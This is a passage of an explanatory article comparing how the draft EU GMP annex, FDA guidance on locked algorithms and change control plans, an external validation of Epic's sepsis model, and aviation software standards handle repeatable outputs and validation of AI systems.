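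They had not published a decision by early November. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* lists the end of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, so publication could come later. The published draft still excludes language models, but it is not yet in force.

### A language model with identical outputs

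Suppose a factory grades its deviation reports with an open-weight language model, running on its own server with batch-invariant kernels. The weights are frozen, and the same report gets the same reply down to the last bit, as in Suzuki's pipeline. This model meets both of the draft's conditions.

The draft would still exclude it, because the next paragraph names large language models as a class. The words "Following the above" suggest that the drafters thought the exclusion followed from the two conditions, but it does not follow for this model. A company could argue that the exclusion should not apply when the reason for it doesn't hold, but an inspector could point to the sentence that such models "should not be used". If the final text keeps the exclusion, it needs a different justification.

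All fourteen hosted deployments in Suzuki's study changed their text on some prompts, so none would meet the draft's definition. Two of them kept the same labels over two days, so they might meet it if "output" means only the label. The draft defines neither "output" nor "input". If a company counts the random seed as an input, even a model that samples its replies can be deterministic.

Drapeau identifies four other requirements that language models would struggle to meet. Producing identical outputs does not satisfy any of them, although running an open-weight model in-house helps with some.

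A manufacturer can control changes to a model by storing the weights and software itself. If it uses a hosted model instead, the provider can alter the model without the manufacturer noticing. Batch invariance makes an unauthorised change easier to detect, though it is not needed to control changes.

Another is the independence of test data, which Drapeau calls unprovable for a model that learned from a huge collection of web pages that its users cannot inspect. The draft offers a way round this by allowing companies to collect test data after training has finished. Deviation reports written after the model's release cannot have been in its training data. They may resemble older reports that were, but so may the reports the factory will write next year.

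Explanations are harder to obtain than identical outputs. When staff ask a language model why it graded a report "low", it generates more text, which may not describe the computation that led to the grade.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness, because a fluent false statement can consist of high-probability tokens. For a task with only three grades, a company could compare the probability given to each grade with how often that grade is correct on its own reports, to learn whether a threshold for "undecided" works on reports of that kind. That result could quickly stop applying, as Pharmaceutical Online's packaging site shows.

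### The FDA and "locked" algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar distinction for medical devices in an April 2019 discussion paper on modifications to AI-based software. It defined a locked algorithm as one that "provides the same result each time the same input ..." and does not change with use, and gave look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers as examples. Most of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were locked.

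The definition combines two properties, but a system can have one without the other. A language model with frozen weights that samples its replies does not change with use, but it may give a different result each time. A classifier that retrains every night is repeatable during the day but may give a different answer the next day.

The FDA used the term mainly to deal with updates. Under its ordinary rules, a manufacturer might need a new review for each significant change, which would be impractical for an algorithm that keeps learning. The paper proposed that manufacturers describe their planned changes in advance. The FDA developed this idea into the predetermined change control plan and issued final guidance on it in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer lists its intended changes, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the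 plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

Under this approach, the regulator can allow the outputs to change as long as each new version passes performance tests that both sides agreed on earlier. This suits software that needs frequent improvement better than a rule that the parameters must stay fixed, but a badly chosen test would let a worse version through.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions about medicines also does not require determinism. Drapeau describes it as a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. The more critical the decision and the more it depends on the model, the more evidence the company needs.

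The question of variable outputs has come up again with generative AI in medical devices. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting to these devices in November 2024, and it considered generative tools for mental health in November 2025.

In April 2026 the FDA took action against a drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, over its use of generative AI. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that the company had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records without adequate review. It had also failed to validate its manufacturing process, and its staff said this requirement had never appeared in the AI agent's output. The FDA replied that using AI did not relieve the company of its responsibilities, and that qualified staff must check AI-written documents.

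### A fixed sepsis model in another hospital

A model can be locked and still perform much worse than its users expect. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used a fixed formula to calculate a score from a patient's record, so the same record gave the same score.

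Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. The discrimination scores of AI agents use the same measure.

Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

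| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were for patients who did not have sepsis.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably came from what counted as a successful prediction. Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. But by then doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and an alert adds little. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection.

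Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It also said the model was meant to find patients whom staff might otherwise miss. Tuning the alert threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not raised the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on Michigan's own patients might have raised it.

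Epic later made changes of that kind. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that the company had revised the model to use a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

The draft annex does not apply to hospitals, but its requirements show which kinds of rule might have helped. The sepsis model would have met the requirements for static parameters and identical outputs. A precise statement of intended use would have had to specify whether an alert after treatment had started counted as a success. Testing on representative data from each hospital would then have revealed the low AUC before staff began receiving alerts.

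### Tracing requirements to code in aviation

Aviation regulators want software to behave deterministically for a different reason. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, developers of the most critical systems must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that each piece of code must also link back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works correctly.

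Suppose a system is required to sound a warning below 500 feet. A reviewer can find the line that compares the altitude with 500, and a tester can try 499 and 501. If another line silences the warning on Tuesdays, the reviewer will find no requirement for it and ask why it is there. Checking the code against the requirements in this way protects against behaviour that no test triggered.

Reviewers cannot trace each part of a trained network to a requirement. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves, because training adjusted them all together. Katz and colleagues' proofs concern the network as a whole and do not explain the purpose of its parts.

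Zietsman attributes the difficulty partly to non-determinism, saying that neural networks do not satisfy the assumption that the same input gives the same output. That is true of language models that sample their replies, but most networks proposed for aircraft can be perfectly repeatable. Even when they are, the link between a requirement and the weights is missing. Zietsman also quotes a report for the EU's aviation regulator, which more accurately describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

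DO-330, a companion standard for the tools that developers use to build and check aircraft software, deals with changes in a way that would suit AI models. A company can reuse an approved tool without new tests if the tool and its environment are unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool has changed, the company must work out which earlier evidence still holds and replace the rest. Under these rules, Suzuki's move to another GPU would have needed justification even though nobody had altered the model.

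The industry is writing a separate standard for machine learning, ED-324, through the European body EUROCAE. Zietsman says it is still in development, with a target date of December 2026. The standard requires records of where the data and the model came from instead of code tracing, and developers must fully define the conditions in which the system will operate. It sets statistical limits on performance instead of requiring deterministic behaviour.
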